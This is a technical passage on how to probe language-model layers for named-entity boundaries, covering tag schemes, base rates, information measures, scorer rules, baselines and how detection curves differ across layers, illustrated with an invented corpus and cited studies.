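| IO | 150 I, 850 O |
| BIO | 100 B, 50 I, 850 O |
| BIOES | 60 S, 40 B, 10 I, 40 E, 850 O |

### Base rates

A probe that always predicts "negative" scores 85% on membership, because 850 of the 1,000 tokens are outside names. It scores 90% on onset or end, because each of the 100 names has only one first token and one last token. Equal scores therefore represent different improvements over this baseline. A probe with 95% accuracy makes 50 errors, which removes two-thirds of the baseline's 150 errors on membership but only half of its 100 on onset.

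The detector from the section on onset identifies perfectly which tokens belong to a name, but it has no information about boundaries. The best it can do is assign every token in a name the label that such tokens most often have.

| Target | Always the most common label | Perfect membership, no boundary information |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 85% | 100% |
| Onset | 90% | 95% |
| End | 90% | 95% |
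| BIO, all three tags | 85% | 95% |
| BIOES, all five tags | 85% | 91% |
| B against I, inside names only | 67% | 67% |

The detector is the same in every row, but its accuracy ranges from 67% to 100%, and only the last row shows that it can't find boundaries. A researcher who saw it score 95% with BIO and 91% with BIOES might conclude that the activations encode starts better than ends, when the detector has no information about either.

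### Splitting the information in a tag

Entropy gives a way to measure how much of a BIO tag is membership and how much is boundary. If a tag $y$ has probability $p(y)$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before looking at the token. The IO tag follows from the BIO tag by rewriting B as I, so the chain rule for entropy gives

$$H(\text{BIO}) = H(\text{IO}) + H(\text{BIO}\mid\text{IO}).$$

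In the invented corpus, $H(\text{IO})$ is 0.61 bits. Once the IO tag is known, the BIO tag is uncertain only for the 15% of tokens inside names, two-thirds of which are B. The entropy is 0.92 bits for each of these tokens, so the second term is $0.15 \times 0.92 = 0.14$ bits. The total is 0.75 bits, and about 82% of it comes from whether a token is inside a name.

Even for the binary onset target, knowing whether a token is part of a name removes about 70% of the entropy, reducing it from 0.47 bits to 0.14.

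BIOES adds 0.13 bits to BIO. Of the 100 tokens tagged B in BIO, 60 become S, and of the 50 tagged I, 40 become E, so

$$H(\text{BIOES}\mid\text{BIO}) = 0.10\times 0.97 + 0.05\times 0.72 \approx 0.13.$$

Membership then accounts for 69% of the 0.88 bits in a BIOES tag.

The information that an activation $h$ carries about the tags splits in the same way. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) gives the general chain rule for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Applied to these tags, it becomes

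$$I(h;\text{BIO}) = I(h;\text{IO}) + I(h;\text{BIO}\mid\text{IO}).$$

An overall BIO score can hide a loss of boundary information. Suppose the activations at one layer carry 0.50 bits about membership and 0.10 bits about the boundary, while those at a later layer carry 0.56 and 0.04. Both layers carry 0.60 bits about the BIO tag, so their BIO scores would be the same even though the later layer has lost more than half of the boundary information.

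### Usable information and conditional probing

Mutual information counts everything that an unlimited computation could recover from the activation, whereas a linear probe recovers only what a linear function can. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but anyone who can't decrypt them learns nothing. Xu and colleagues define a quantity for a limited set $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear probes:

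$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R).$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set $\mathcal V$ can reach when it predicts label $Y$ from input $R$. Subtracting it from the lowest average loss without any input gives the usable information, also called $\mathcal V$-information. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. Computation can create $\mathcal V$-information, as decryption does, but it can't create mutual information. This explains why probe scores can rise from layer to layer.

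Estimating usable information takes two trained models, one given the input and one given an empty input, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains. The empty-input model estimates the label's entropy. In the invented corpus, where that entropy is 0.75 bits, a BIO probe with an average loss of 0.20 bits on held-out text would have extracted about 0.55 bits.

*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) warns that usable information is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information, which is true for predictors in general. But for a softmax probe with a bias term, it is a lower bound, apart from estimation error. Such a probe can match any tag frequencies without an input, so its $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ equals the true entropy.

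The 0.75 bits therefore still split into 0.61 and 0.14 for linear probes, but the information the probes extract need not add up in the same way. A three-way probe uses one set of weights to keep both the membership loss and the boundary loss low. Separately trained probes may have an advantage because each can fit just one of these. But the three-way probe can draw a bent boundary around names, while a binary IO probe can draw only a flat one. The sum of the separate results can be higher or lower than the three-way result, so subtracting an IO probe's information from a BIO probe's does not reliably measure the information about onset.

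A better method is conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced to measure what an activation adds to a known baseline. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the activation $h$, train another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, and take the difference in performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0]).$$

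With negative loss as the measure of performance, this estimates $I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y\mid B)$. To isolate onset, a researcher can use the correct IO tag as the baseline. That tag already identifies the O tokens, so the probe uses the activation only to separate B from I.

For a linear probe, this means training B against I on the tokens inside names. If that probe's loss is $L$ bits per inside token, the conditional information in the invented corpus is $0.15\,(0.92 - L)$ bits per token. A loss of 0.32 would mean the probe extracted 0.09 of the 0.14 bits available. The same method applies to the end target, and to measure what BIOES adds, the baseline is the correct BIO tag. The probe should then have separate weights for tokens tagged B and tokens tagged I, because separating B from S may need a different direction than separating I from E.

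### Accuracy, tag F1 and span F1

Token accuracy is the share of tokens with the correct tag, and the many O tokens dominate it. F1 for a single tag leaves out tokens that correctly lack that tag:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the tokens that correctly received the tag, $FP$ those that wrongly received it and $FN$ those that wrongly did not. The detector with perfect membership and no boundary information tags all 150 inside tokens B, so its F1 is 0.80 for B, 0 for I and 1 for O. The average is 0.60, but with BIOES it falls to 0.31, because the detector tags every inside token S and gets 0 for three of the five tags. Averaged F1 exposes the missing boundaries better than accuracy does, but it still isn't comparable between schemes.

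Span-level F1 requires turning the tags into names first. If the detector tags every inside token B, the output is 150 one-token names, of which 60 are correct, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot 60}{150+100} = 0.48.$$

With IO tags, the same detector would get 1.00, because no names in this corpus touch and the decoding rule supplies the boundaries.

The same thing can happen with BIO tags. If names averaged more than two tokens, as they might after a tokenizer splits them, the I tag would be more common than B. The detector would then tag every token in a name as I, so no name would start with B. A scoring program that accepts an I after an O as the start of a name would give the detector a perfect score, but one that requires a B would give it zero.

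### How scorers handle invalid tags

A probe predicts each tag separately, so sequences such as O I are bound to occur. The standard scoring script for CoNLL-2003, *conlleval*, repairs them by starting a name at the I. Three research projects noticed unexpectedly high scores for some models from NCRF++, a popular tagging toolkit. Lignos and Kamyab then discovered that NCRF++ used a stricter rule, which appears to start a name only at a valid opening tag.

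Discarding names with invalid tag sequences can raise F1. Lignos and Kamyab describe a tagger whose training data included "Jones" as the second word of people's names but never included "Charity" as a name. Given "Charity Jones", it tags "Charity" as O and "Jones" as I-PER. The lenient rule accepts "Jones" as a name, which adds a false name to the count as well as a missed one. Under the strict rule, "Jones" is discarded and the only error is the missed name.

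They trained LSTM taggers without a CRF and scored the same output both ways. The table gives F1 on the CoNLL-2003 test set, averaged over ten runs, for three ways of representing a word's characters.

| Character input | BIO, lenient | BIOES, lenient | BIO, strict | BIOES, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.98 | 88.21 | 88.41 | 88.78 |
| LSTM | 89.93 | 90.20 | 90.49 | 90.76 |
| Convolutional network | 89.88 | 89.99 | 90.46 | 90.62 |

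Strict scoring adds 0.4 to 0.6 points, while changing from BIO to BIOES adds 0.1 to 0.4. Comparing a BIO score from the lenient scorer with a BIOES score from the strict one would show a gain of about 0.8 points, most of it due to the scorer. When Lignos and Kamyab added a CRF, which rarely produces invalid sequences, the difference between the scorers almost disappeared.

Early in training, when the taggers were still poor, the gap reached several points. A linear probe on an uninformative layer may also produce many invalid sequences, so the scoring rule could change both the height and the shape of a probing curve. No one seems to have measured this effect for probes.

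Invalid BIOES sequences are harder to repair, since it isn't clear how many names B-PER E-PER E-PER should contain. Mismatched entity types also make a sequence invalid. In Lester's example, a model tags the organisation "First National Bank" as B-ORG I-MISC E-ORG. *conlleval* counts this as three names, all wrong, but NCRF++ ignores the type of the middle tag and finds the correct name.

The differences persist in recent work. *Diffusion-MF* (2026), a tagger tested on CoNLL-2003, ignores incomplete names. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024) applies the lenient repair to human annotation when it standardises datasets. The repair corrected 108 errors, but 32 cases in a Galician dataset needed manual correction, and the repair would have mislabelled 14 of them.

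Lignos and Kamyab recommend that a scorer accept only valid tag sequences, and that invalid ones be repaired in a separate, documented step. For probes, reporting span F1 with and without the repair would show how much of the score depends on it. The loss on each target doesn't depend on the repair, because it is computed without decoding.

### What each baseline rules out

A probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model has computed about names. The table lists what a researcher can conclude when a probe beats each baseline.

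| Baseline | Membership | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | The score doesn't come only from the many O tokens. | The score doesn't come only from the many tokens that start no name. |
| Embedding layer | The activation adds to the word's identity, as "of" requires. | The activation adds to the word's usual position, as "York" requires. |
| Random label for each word | The probe does more than memorise which words occur in names. | The probe does more than memorise which words start names. |
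| Word vectors of the token and its neighbours | A simple combination of nearby words is not enough. | A simple check on the previous word is not enough. |
| Correct IO tag | Not applicable, because it is the answer. | The activation carries information about the boundary itself. |

The embedding layer holds a vector for each token before the model adds any context. It is a strong baseline for both targets because many words have a usual label, as "Qatar" does in an example from *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026).

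However, subtracting the embedding layer's score can mislead. Suppose a layer encodes that "York" continues a name but has lost much of the word's identity. It may score below the embedding layer on onset, even though it contains boundary information that the embedding layer lacks. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both the embedding and the layer's activation, so the activation only has to add what the embedding is missing.

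Hewitt and colleagues compared subtraction with conditional probing on ELMo, an older language model with two LSTM layers. For parts of speech, subtraction gave 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent drop between layers therefore came from information already in the word embeddings. For named entities, the methods gave similar results, with 0.24 and 0.23 bits from subtraction and 0.25 and 0.24 from conditional probing. Because the paper reports one figure for the complete entity label, a change in information about where entities begin could go unnoticed.

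### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for probes that memorise words. They give every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "York" is given B, it is labelled B in both "New York" and "York Minster". A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

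For part-of-speech tagging on ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved real accuracy but made the probe much better at memorising the random labels. Shrinking that layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points.

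Applying this method directly to name tags causes a problem with base rates. Hewitt and Liang draw the random labels in proportion to the real ones. In the invented corpus, about 85% of the random labels would then be negative for membership and 90% for onset. A probe could reach roughly those accuracies on the random task by always predicting the negative label, without memorising anything. Even a perfect probe would then have a selectivity of only about 15 points on membership and 10 on onset, so the selectivity scores aren't comparable either.

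*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measures selectivity as a difference in AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing whatever the base rate. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's reasoning will recover the correct answer when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning are more likely to recover it, so one control tests whether the probes detect more than position by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

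For onset, the equivalent control would shuffle the B and I labels among the occurrences of each word inside names. "Maria" would usually stay B and "Festival" I, but the labels of "York" would be mixed up. A probe that relied on word identity alone would do about as well as before, so any drop would show that it uses context. For membership, the control would shuffle the I and O labels among all occurrences of a word such as "of".

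Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the real task with ELMo's second layer than with its first, but 5.4 points more selective. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, which makes random labels harder to memorise. The probe proposed in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective in the paper's comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe.

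High selectivity also does not by itself show that a representation encodes the property being probed, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interprets it that way. A selective onset probe might only detect that the previous word is "visited", and the random labels used to measure selectivity don't test for this because they ignore context.

### Neighbouring words

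In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes with 64 hidden units to predict a nearby word, from a vocabulary of 8,282, using a single BERT activation. Accuracy peaked at 62.3% for the next word and 51.2% for the previous one, compared with about 12% or less at the embedding layer. For words two positions away, accuracy peaked at 24.2%.

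From this they proposed the context-only hypothesis, that a probe might learn its task from the identities of neighbouring words without any linguistic structure in the activation. They argue that comparing the probe with random-label or embedding-layer baselines can't rule this out, because neither baseline depends on the words around the token.

The neighbouring-word task suggests a baseline, though it is itself a measurement. A researcher could train a linear onset probe on only the embedding-layer vectors of a token and the one before it. For a membership or end probe on BERT, the baseline should also include the next token's vector. For a causal model, it should omit that vector because the model computes the activation without the next token. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) confirms this limit for GPT, whose contextual embeddings at positions before a sentence's object identified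 the object no better than chance.

Beating such a baseline would not refute the context-only hypothesis, because the activation might encode the same neighbours in a more convenient form, or also encode words further away. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that any baseline can settle the question while researchers don't fully understand the activations.

The hypothesis is a smaller problem for onset probes than for grammar probes. Onset is a relation between a token and the one before it, so a probe that combines information about "visited" and "York" has found much of what the label requires. A linear baseline on two word vectors can do little more than check whether the previous word looks like ordinary text. If the activation contains the boundary itself, an onset probe should therefore beat this baseline on adjacent names such as "Anna" and "Marco".

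All of these comparisons need enough training data. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that probes for grammatical relations trained on up to 1,024 examples did better on BERT's embedding layer than on its sixth layer, but with more data the sixth layer was clearly better. The small samples seem to have favoured simple clues from frequent words. In a typed BIOES probe, tags such as E-ORG may have only a few hundred examples, so the ranking of the layers could depend on how many names the researcher has annotated.

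## Why onset, membership and end can give different layer curves

Even with unlimited annotation, the probing curves for onset, membership and end could have different shapes. The three targets depend on different words, and a transformer combines information from different words layer by layer. The transformer's design suggests a shape for each curve, but these predictions are mostly untested. The closest measurements differ from one another in much more than the target.

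### What each layer adds

At the embedding layer, GPT-2 and BERT add a vector for the token's position in the text to the token's own vector, while Llama models introduce position later, through attention. A probe on this layer can learn little more than how often each word has each label, but that is enough to predict most membership labels correctly.

The word's identity helps much less with onset. Newspapers tend to give a person's full name once and only the surname after that. In "John Smith resigned, but Smith denied the charge", the first "Smith" is tagged I and the second is tagged B. If "Smith" starts a name in 60% of its occurrences, a probe that uses only the word's identity will be wrong about the other 40%.

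With a single attention head, and leaving out normalisation, the first attention step turns the vector at token $i$ of a causal model into

$$h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,V h_j^{(0)},$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $V$ is a learned matrix. If nearly all the weight is on the previous token, the result holds information about the previous word as well as the current one. Let $u_i$ be 1 for a word that usually occurs in names and 0 for any other word. The rule

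$$u_i - u_{i-1} > \tfrac12$$

then marks "York" as a start after "visited" but not after "New". A linear probe can apply this rule, because it is only a weighted sum and a threshold. Onset scores should therefore rise steeply in the first layer or two.

The rule fails on "Bank of England". The word "of" is usually outside names, so the difference at "England" is 1 and the rule wrongly starts a new name there. To avoid this error, the model has to identify this "of" as part of a name. The first layer can store that information at "of" after attending to "Bank", and the second layer can copy it to "England".

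Touching names cause the opposite error. In "Anna Marco Polo", the difference at "Marco" is 0, so the rule misses the start of the second name. Whether two name words belong together depends on the pair, and a sum of separate word scores can't express that. The feed-forward part of each layer can combine the two words because it applies a nonlinear function to the token's vector. Onset scores should therefore keep rising on touching names, and on names that contain ordinary words, after they have levelled off on simple names.

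Membership should also improve with context, because of words like "of". But it starts higher and has less room to rise.

In a causal model, depth can only bring an end probe closer to the limit that the missing next token sets at every layer. One way is through the model's forecast of the next token, which is easiest to read at the top. There the model computes a score for each possible next token $v$ as $u_v\cdot h_i^{(L)}$ (again leaving out normalisation), where $u_v$ is now a learned vector for that token. At "New York", the difference between the scores for "office" and "Film" is

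$$(u_{\text{office}} - u_{\text{Film}})\cdot h_i^{(L)}.$$

This is a single direction in activation space, so a linear end probe could use it. The end curve might therefore keep rising to the last layer even if membership becomes harder to decode there.

In a bidirectional encoder, the first layer can attend to the next token as easily as to the previous one, so onset and end scores should rise together, apart from differences in how recognisable first and last words are. A causal model trained to process text from right to left should show the reverse of the usual pattern, with onset scores limited at every layer and end scores able to rise across layers.

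Typed tags also require the probe to identify the entity's type. *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* gives the example "Harry Potter is a book title. The book is titled Harry Potter." Its tagger, EMBER, labels the first mention as a person and the second as a work of art. At the first mention, no layer has the information needed to correct the mistake. At the second, the information is available, but the model must connect the name with "book" and "titled". If that takes several layers, a typed curve will level off later than an untyped one.

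### What happens to word identity

The embedding layer's clue is the word's identity, which becomes harder to decode in later layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on every layer of 19 models to predict the dictionary form of English words, such as "walk" for "walked". The accuracy of linear probes started at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined with depth, most steeply in encoders such as BERT and more gradually in causal models. Probes for grammatical features such as tense and number stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at all layers.

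Li and Subramani also compared the outputs of attention heads with the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In the middle layers, probes for a word's dictionary form scored roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream. This fits the account above, in which attention adds context while the residual stream keeps the word.

A membership probe only has to detect whether a word is of a kind that occurs in names, not identify the exact word. Its score may therefore remain stable, like the scores for tense and number, when word identity becomes harder to decode. Predicting dictionary forms is also hard because there are so many of them, and rare ones caused most of the errors. Li and Subramani accept that this could explain part of the difference. A membership probe that relies on memorised words should still lose accuracy in deep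 layers, most of all on names that were rare in its training data.

### Early detection and later typing

*ToMMeR*, the entity mention detector introduced earlier, nearly reached its best performance after the first of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers. It also found largely the same mentions from different layers. But the detector has two advantages over an ordinary probe, so these results may not mean that a causal model has nearly everything needed to find a complete name after a single layer.

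It scores a candidate span from token $i$ to token $j$ by combining five numbers:

$$\hat p_{ij} = \theta\cdot\left(m_{ij},\ \max_{i<k\le j} m_{kj},\ \min_{i<k\le j} m_{kj},\ v_j,\ v_{j+1}\right).$$

The match $m_{ij}$ measures how similar the activations at the two tokens are after a learned projection of each. The maximum and minimum measure the same similarity for the tokens in between, and $v_j$ is the output of a linear probe at the last token. The fifth number, $v_{j+1}$, comes from the token after the span. For "New York" in "the New York office", the detector uses the activation at "office", which is not an input to an end probe at "York".

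The detector can also accept overlapping spans. In "New York Film Festival", it may mark both "New York" and the complete name, so it doesn't have to determine whether the name ends at "York". The flat annotation behind BIOES labels does require this, so an end probe on the same model could have a lower curve with a different shape.

The curve also doesn't show how onset develops. The formula doesn't score a span's first token separately, and that token affects the score only through its match with the last token. The plot starts after the first layer, with no measurement at the embedding layer, so it would miss the predicted steep rise in onset between those two points.

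*ToMMeR* provides some evidence that access to the next token matters. With an added classifier for entity types, encoders did not consistently outperform causal models. On CoNLL-2003, F1 was 86.8 with Llama-3.2-3B, 85.0 with BERT and 87.3 with RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. Reading one extra token may have removed much of the causal model's disadvantage, but Llama-3.2-3B is also more than 20 times larger than either encoder, which could have the same effect.

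Typing appears to improve in later layers. Popovič and Färber plotted the typing score for GPT-2 XL at different layers and found a clear trend, with earlier layers less suitable. Their probe was given the correct span and predicted the name's type from its last token, so the plot doesn't show where the model separates B from I.

For the complete tagger, they chose the layer for the typed BIO probe by trying several and keeping the best:

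| Model | Layers | Chosen for CoNLL-2003 | Chosen for OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 8 (67%) | 12 (100%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 36 (75%) | 30 (63%) |
| GPT-J | 28 | 12 (43%) | 16 (57%) |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 15 (63%) | 14 (58%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 21 (66%) | 17 (53%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 22 (69%) | 19 (59%) |

In 13 of the 14 cases, the chosen layer is in the second half of the model. That agrees with the prediction about types, but a simple version of the prediction also implies that OntoNotes, which has 18 types, should need deeper layers than CoNLL-2003, which has four. In five of the seven models, the layer chosen for OntoNotes was shallower. The chosen layer is weak evidence, though, because it shows only which layer scored highest, and when several layers score almost the same, that is a matter of chance.

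It would be easy to conclude from these two studies that models find names early and work out their types later. That may be true, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish it:

| | *ToMMeR* layer curve | EMBER layer curve |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether a span is a mention | The type of a mention |
| Model | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-2 XL |
| Input to the probe | Activations across the span and at the next token | Activation at one token |
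| Size of the probe | Under 300,000 parameters | About 6.6 million weights in its first layer, at the best setting |
| Training labels | GPT-3.5 annotation of varied text | Human annotation |

Any of these differences could change the shape of a curve. The typing probe is larger and can compute more itself, so it should depend less on later layers. This makes probe size a less likely explanation, but the model or the data could still have an effect.

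With Llama-3.2-1B, *ToMMeR*'s complete tagger detects mentions from layer 6 but appears to classify them from layer 11. This is only a hint that detection and typing favour different layers, because the layers are a design choice and the paper reports no layer curve for typing. The paper also cites Sakata and colleagues (2025), who found entity information concentrated in early layers and easy to separate linearly. Some of what a typing probe needs may therefore be available early too.

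### Edge probing

Most of what researchers know about named entities and layers comes from edge probing, a method that two groups introduced in 2019. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) describes how it works. The probe takes a span, such as "Barack Obama", and combines the activations of the span's tokens into one vector, for instance by averaging them. A classifier then assigns the vector a label, such as PERSON.

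In edge probing, the probe receives the span "New York Film Festival" and has to label it "event". Unlike a probe trained on BIO tags, it doesn't have to find where the name starts or ends. Averaging the activations over the span also hides whether a layer distinguishes "New" from "York" by position, and a layer that doesn't can still score well. A typing curve from edge probing therefore doesn't show how well each layer encodes onset.

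An edge-probing dataset can also include items with no entity label, in which case the probe must partly learn membership as well as type. The CoNLL-2003 version that Ray Choudhury and Kalra used has 203,621 training items, but the training data contains only 23,499 entities, so the items seem to be single tokens, most of them outside names. A probe trained on that version learns typed membership, while a probe trained only on complete names learns just their types. Two studies can therefore both report "named entity recognition by edge probing" but measure different targets.

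*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used edge probing to compare the depths at which BERT handles different tasks. Parts of speech came first, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which mentions refer to the same thing). This order fits the idea that identifying an entity's type takes context, but it doesn't show how that task compares with finding the entity's boundaries.

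They summarised each task's layers in two ways. For the first, a single probe reads a weighted average of all layers and learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ along with the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer under those weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\,s^{(\ell)}$. For the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

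$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

The expected layer does not depend on the starting score. Suppose membership starts at 0.90 and gains 0.04 at layer 2 and 0.02 at layer 10, while within-span onset starts at 0.30 and gains 0.40 and 0.20 at the same layers. Both have an expected layer of 4.7, although word identity accounts for nearly all of the final membership score and only a third of the final onset score.

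The series of probes also produces a different curve, because each probe keeps access to all the lower layers. The score should hardly ever fall from one probe to the next, so a drop like the one at the last layer in *ToMMeR* would not appear. The expected layer therefore shows where useful information first becomes available, unlike an ordinary probing curve, which shows where that information is easy to read.

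Later work weakens the idea that each task has its own place in the model. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order of tasks in BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, but the layer weights had peaks and valleys, and no single layer held all the important information. Its summary of the earlier order puts named entities before dependency parsing, so the order of these two tasks seems uncertain. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) built a probe called GridLoc that also accounts for token position, training round and random seed. They found stronger regularities than the one across layers, and they doubt that depth is the best way to explain what BERT does.

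### Tests closer to boundaries

*ToMMeR* cites Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), who showed that causal models can learn formal grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of symbols. A linear probe could read boundaries from the models' activations. This shows that a causal model can learn to represent boundaries when its training text is generated by rules that define them.

The result may not carry over to the ends of names. In an artificial grammar, the rules can make it clear from the symbols so far that a phrase is over. In news text, the words "the New York" don't determine whether "Film" comes next. An end probe could do very well on a synthetic language but reach its limit at an early layer on news text, even if both models use the same mechanism.

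Feucht and colleagues found that token identity is lost in early layers at the last tokens of well-known entities. If this loss reflects the model's recognition of a familiar name, an end probe could detect it in those layers. The model's next-token prediction may become readable only much later. An end curve could therefore rise twice, first for familiar names and then for names whose end depends on what the model predicts will follow. No one appears to have tested this.

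None of these studies reports separate scores for B, I and E at each layer of one model. The prediction that onset, membership and end follow different curves is therefore based on how transformers work and on indirect evidence.

### Different curves from the same information

Curves can also differ when the model treats all three targets alike. Suppose a probe is tested on the invented corpus of 100 names and 150 name tokens from the discussion of probe scores. It finds 40% of the name tokens at an early layer, 70% at a middle layer and all of them at a late one, and never flags an ordinary word. It has no information about boundaries at any layer, so it tags every token it finds as B.

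| Name tokens found | Membership F1 | F1 for the B tag | Span F1 | AUC, B against I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Membership rises by 0.43, the B tag by 0.30 and span F1 by 0.18, although boundary information never changes. Only the last column shows that it is constant, so a researcher who plotted the first three might wrongly conclude that boundaries develop more slowly than membership.

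Incomplete annotation can also flatten an F1 curve. Over 13 benchmarks, *ToMMeR* had a recall of 92.6% but a precision of only 23.2%, because the benchmarks leave out many valid mentions. This gave an F1 of 37.1. If recall at another layer were 10 points lower and precision unchanged, F1 would still be 36.2, so the curve would barely show the loss of detected names. *ToMMeR* plots recall and precision next to F1, which would make such a loss visible.

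Overlap between training and test data matters most at the embedding layer. Ray Choudhury and Kalra calculated how many test items a classifier could label correctly because the same word or span occurs in the training data with only one label. The share was 87% for name labeling in CoNLL-2003 and 71% in OntoNotes. The CoNLL figure is less striking because most of its items seem to be ordinary words outside names.

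Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items from the test sets and compared trained encoders with encoders of the same design with random weights. On text chunking, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% with trained BERT and by 25% with random BERT. The random encoders also lost more on both datasets of names. Ray Choudhury and Kalra used only the top layer, but repeated words probably also raise the scores of layers that carry little context, making the layer curve start higher and rise less. Because word identity helps membership more than onset, repeated words could produce much of the difference between those two curves.

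The probe's training can distort a curve too. Li and Subramani used ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If activations at one layer are $c$ times larger than at another but otherwise the same, the probe's predictions there are those it would make with a penalty of $\lambda/c^2$. A fixed penalty is therefore stricter at layers with small activations. It also shrinks a direction with singular value $\sigma$ by the factor

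$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda},$$

so it suppresses directions in which the activations vary little. If membership lies along a high-variance direction and onset along a low-variance one, the penalty could hide onset at some layers and leave membership almost untouched.

The largest activation values in the middle layers reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Li and Subramani found that probe accuracy remained high in layers with such large values, so the distortion was not severe for their targets. Standardising the activations or choosing the penalty separately at each layer would reduce the risk of distortion for onset.

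The effect of probe capacity is harder to separate from what the model computes. If the early layers represent both "Anna" and "Marco" but don't combine them, a probe with a hidden layer could combine them itself, while a linear probe would need a later layer where the model has already combined them. The linear probe's onset curve would then rise later than the nonlinear probe's, although both probes use the same activations.

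### Telling the explanations apart

Onset and end are equally common, so base rates can't explain a difference between their layer curves. A researcher can also use the same probe, training size and metric for both. The two scores may already differ at the embedding layer, because last words such as "Festival" and "Inc." may be easier or harder to recognise than first words. The gap should change with depth in a causal model and stay roughly the same in a bidirectional encoder.

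Matched pairs would give a stricter test. Each pair has the same token at the same position in two texts, with opposite labels. The two activations are identical at the embedding layer, so any probe gets one right and one wrong. Accuracy there is exactly 50% for every target, and base rates and memorised words can't raise it. The entries for later layers are predictions, except for the end target in a causal model, where 50% follows from the definition.

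| Target | Example pair | Embedding layer | Later layers, causal model | Later layers, bidirectional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | "of" in "Bank of England" and in "Results of Belgian first" | 50% | Rises | Rises |
| Onset | "York" in "visited York" and in "New York" | 50% | Rises early | Rises early |
| End | "York" in "the New York office" and in "the New York Film Festival" | 50% | Stays at 50% | Rises early |

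If onset and membership still rise at different layers on such pairs, the difference can't come from base rates or the metric. It could still come from the probe, so the researcher should repeat the test with a probe that has a small hidden layer. If the two curves then coincide, the earlier gap came from the limits of a linear probe.

The pairs consist entirely of ambiguous tokens, which are a small part of ordinary text, so they show when a model resolves the ambiguity but not how well a probe would label a newspaper. The text before "York" is also identical in the end pairs, so they can't test whether a probe uses the model's forecast of the next token. A researcher could test this on natural text by training a baseline probe on the model's next-token probabilities, then adding a layer's activation to its input. If adding the activation doesn't improve on the baseline, the end probe was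 relying on the forecast. If it does, the activation also carries some sign of a completed name.

A randomly initialised copy of the model is a useful control for onset. The copy has learned nothing about names, but its attention still mixes information from earlier tokens into each activation. If its onset curve also rises in the first layers, part of the rise in the trained model comes from this mixing. Repeating each probe with several random seeds would show which differences between layers are larger than chance.
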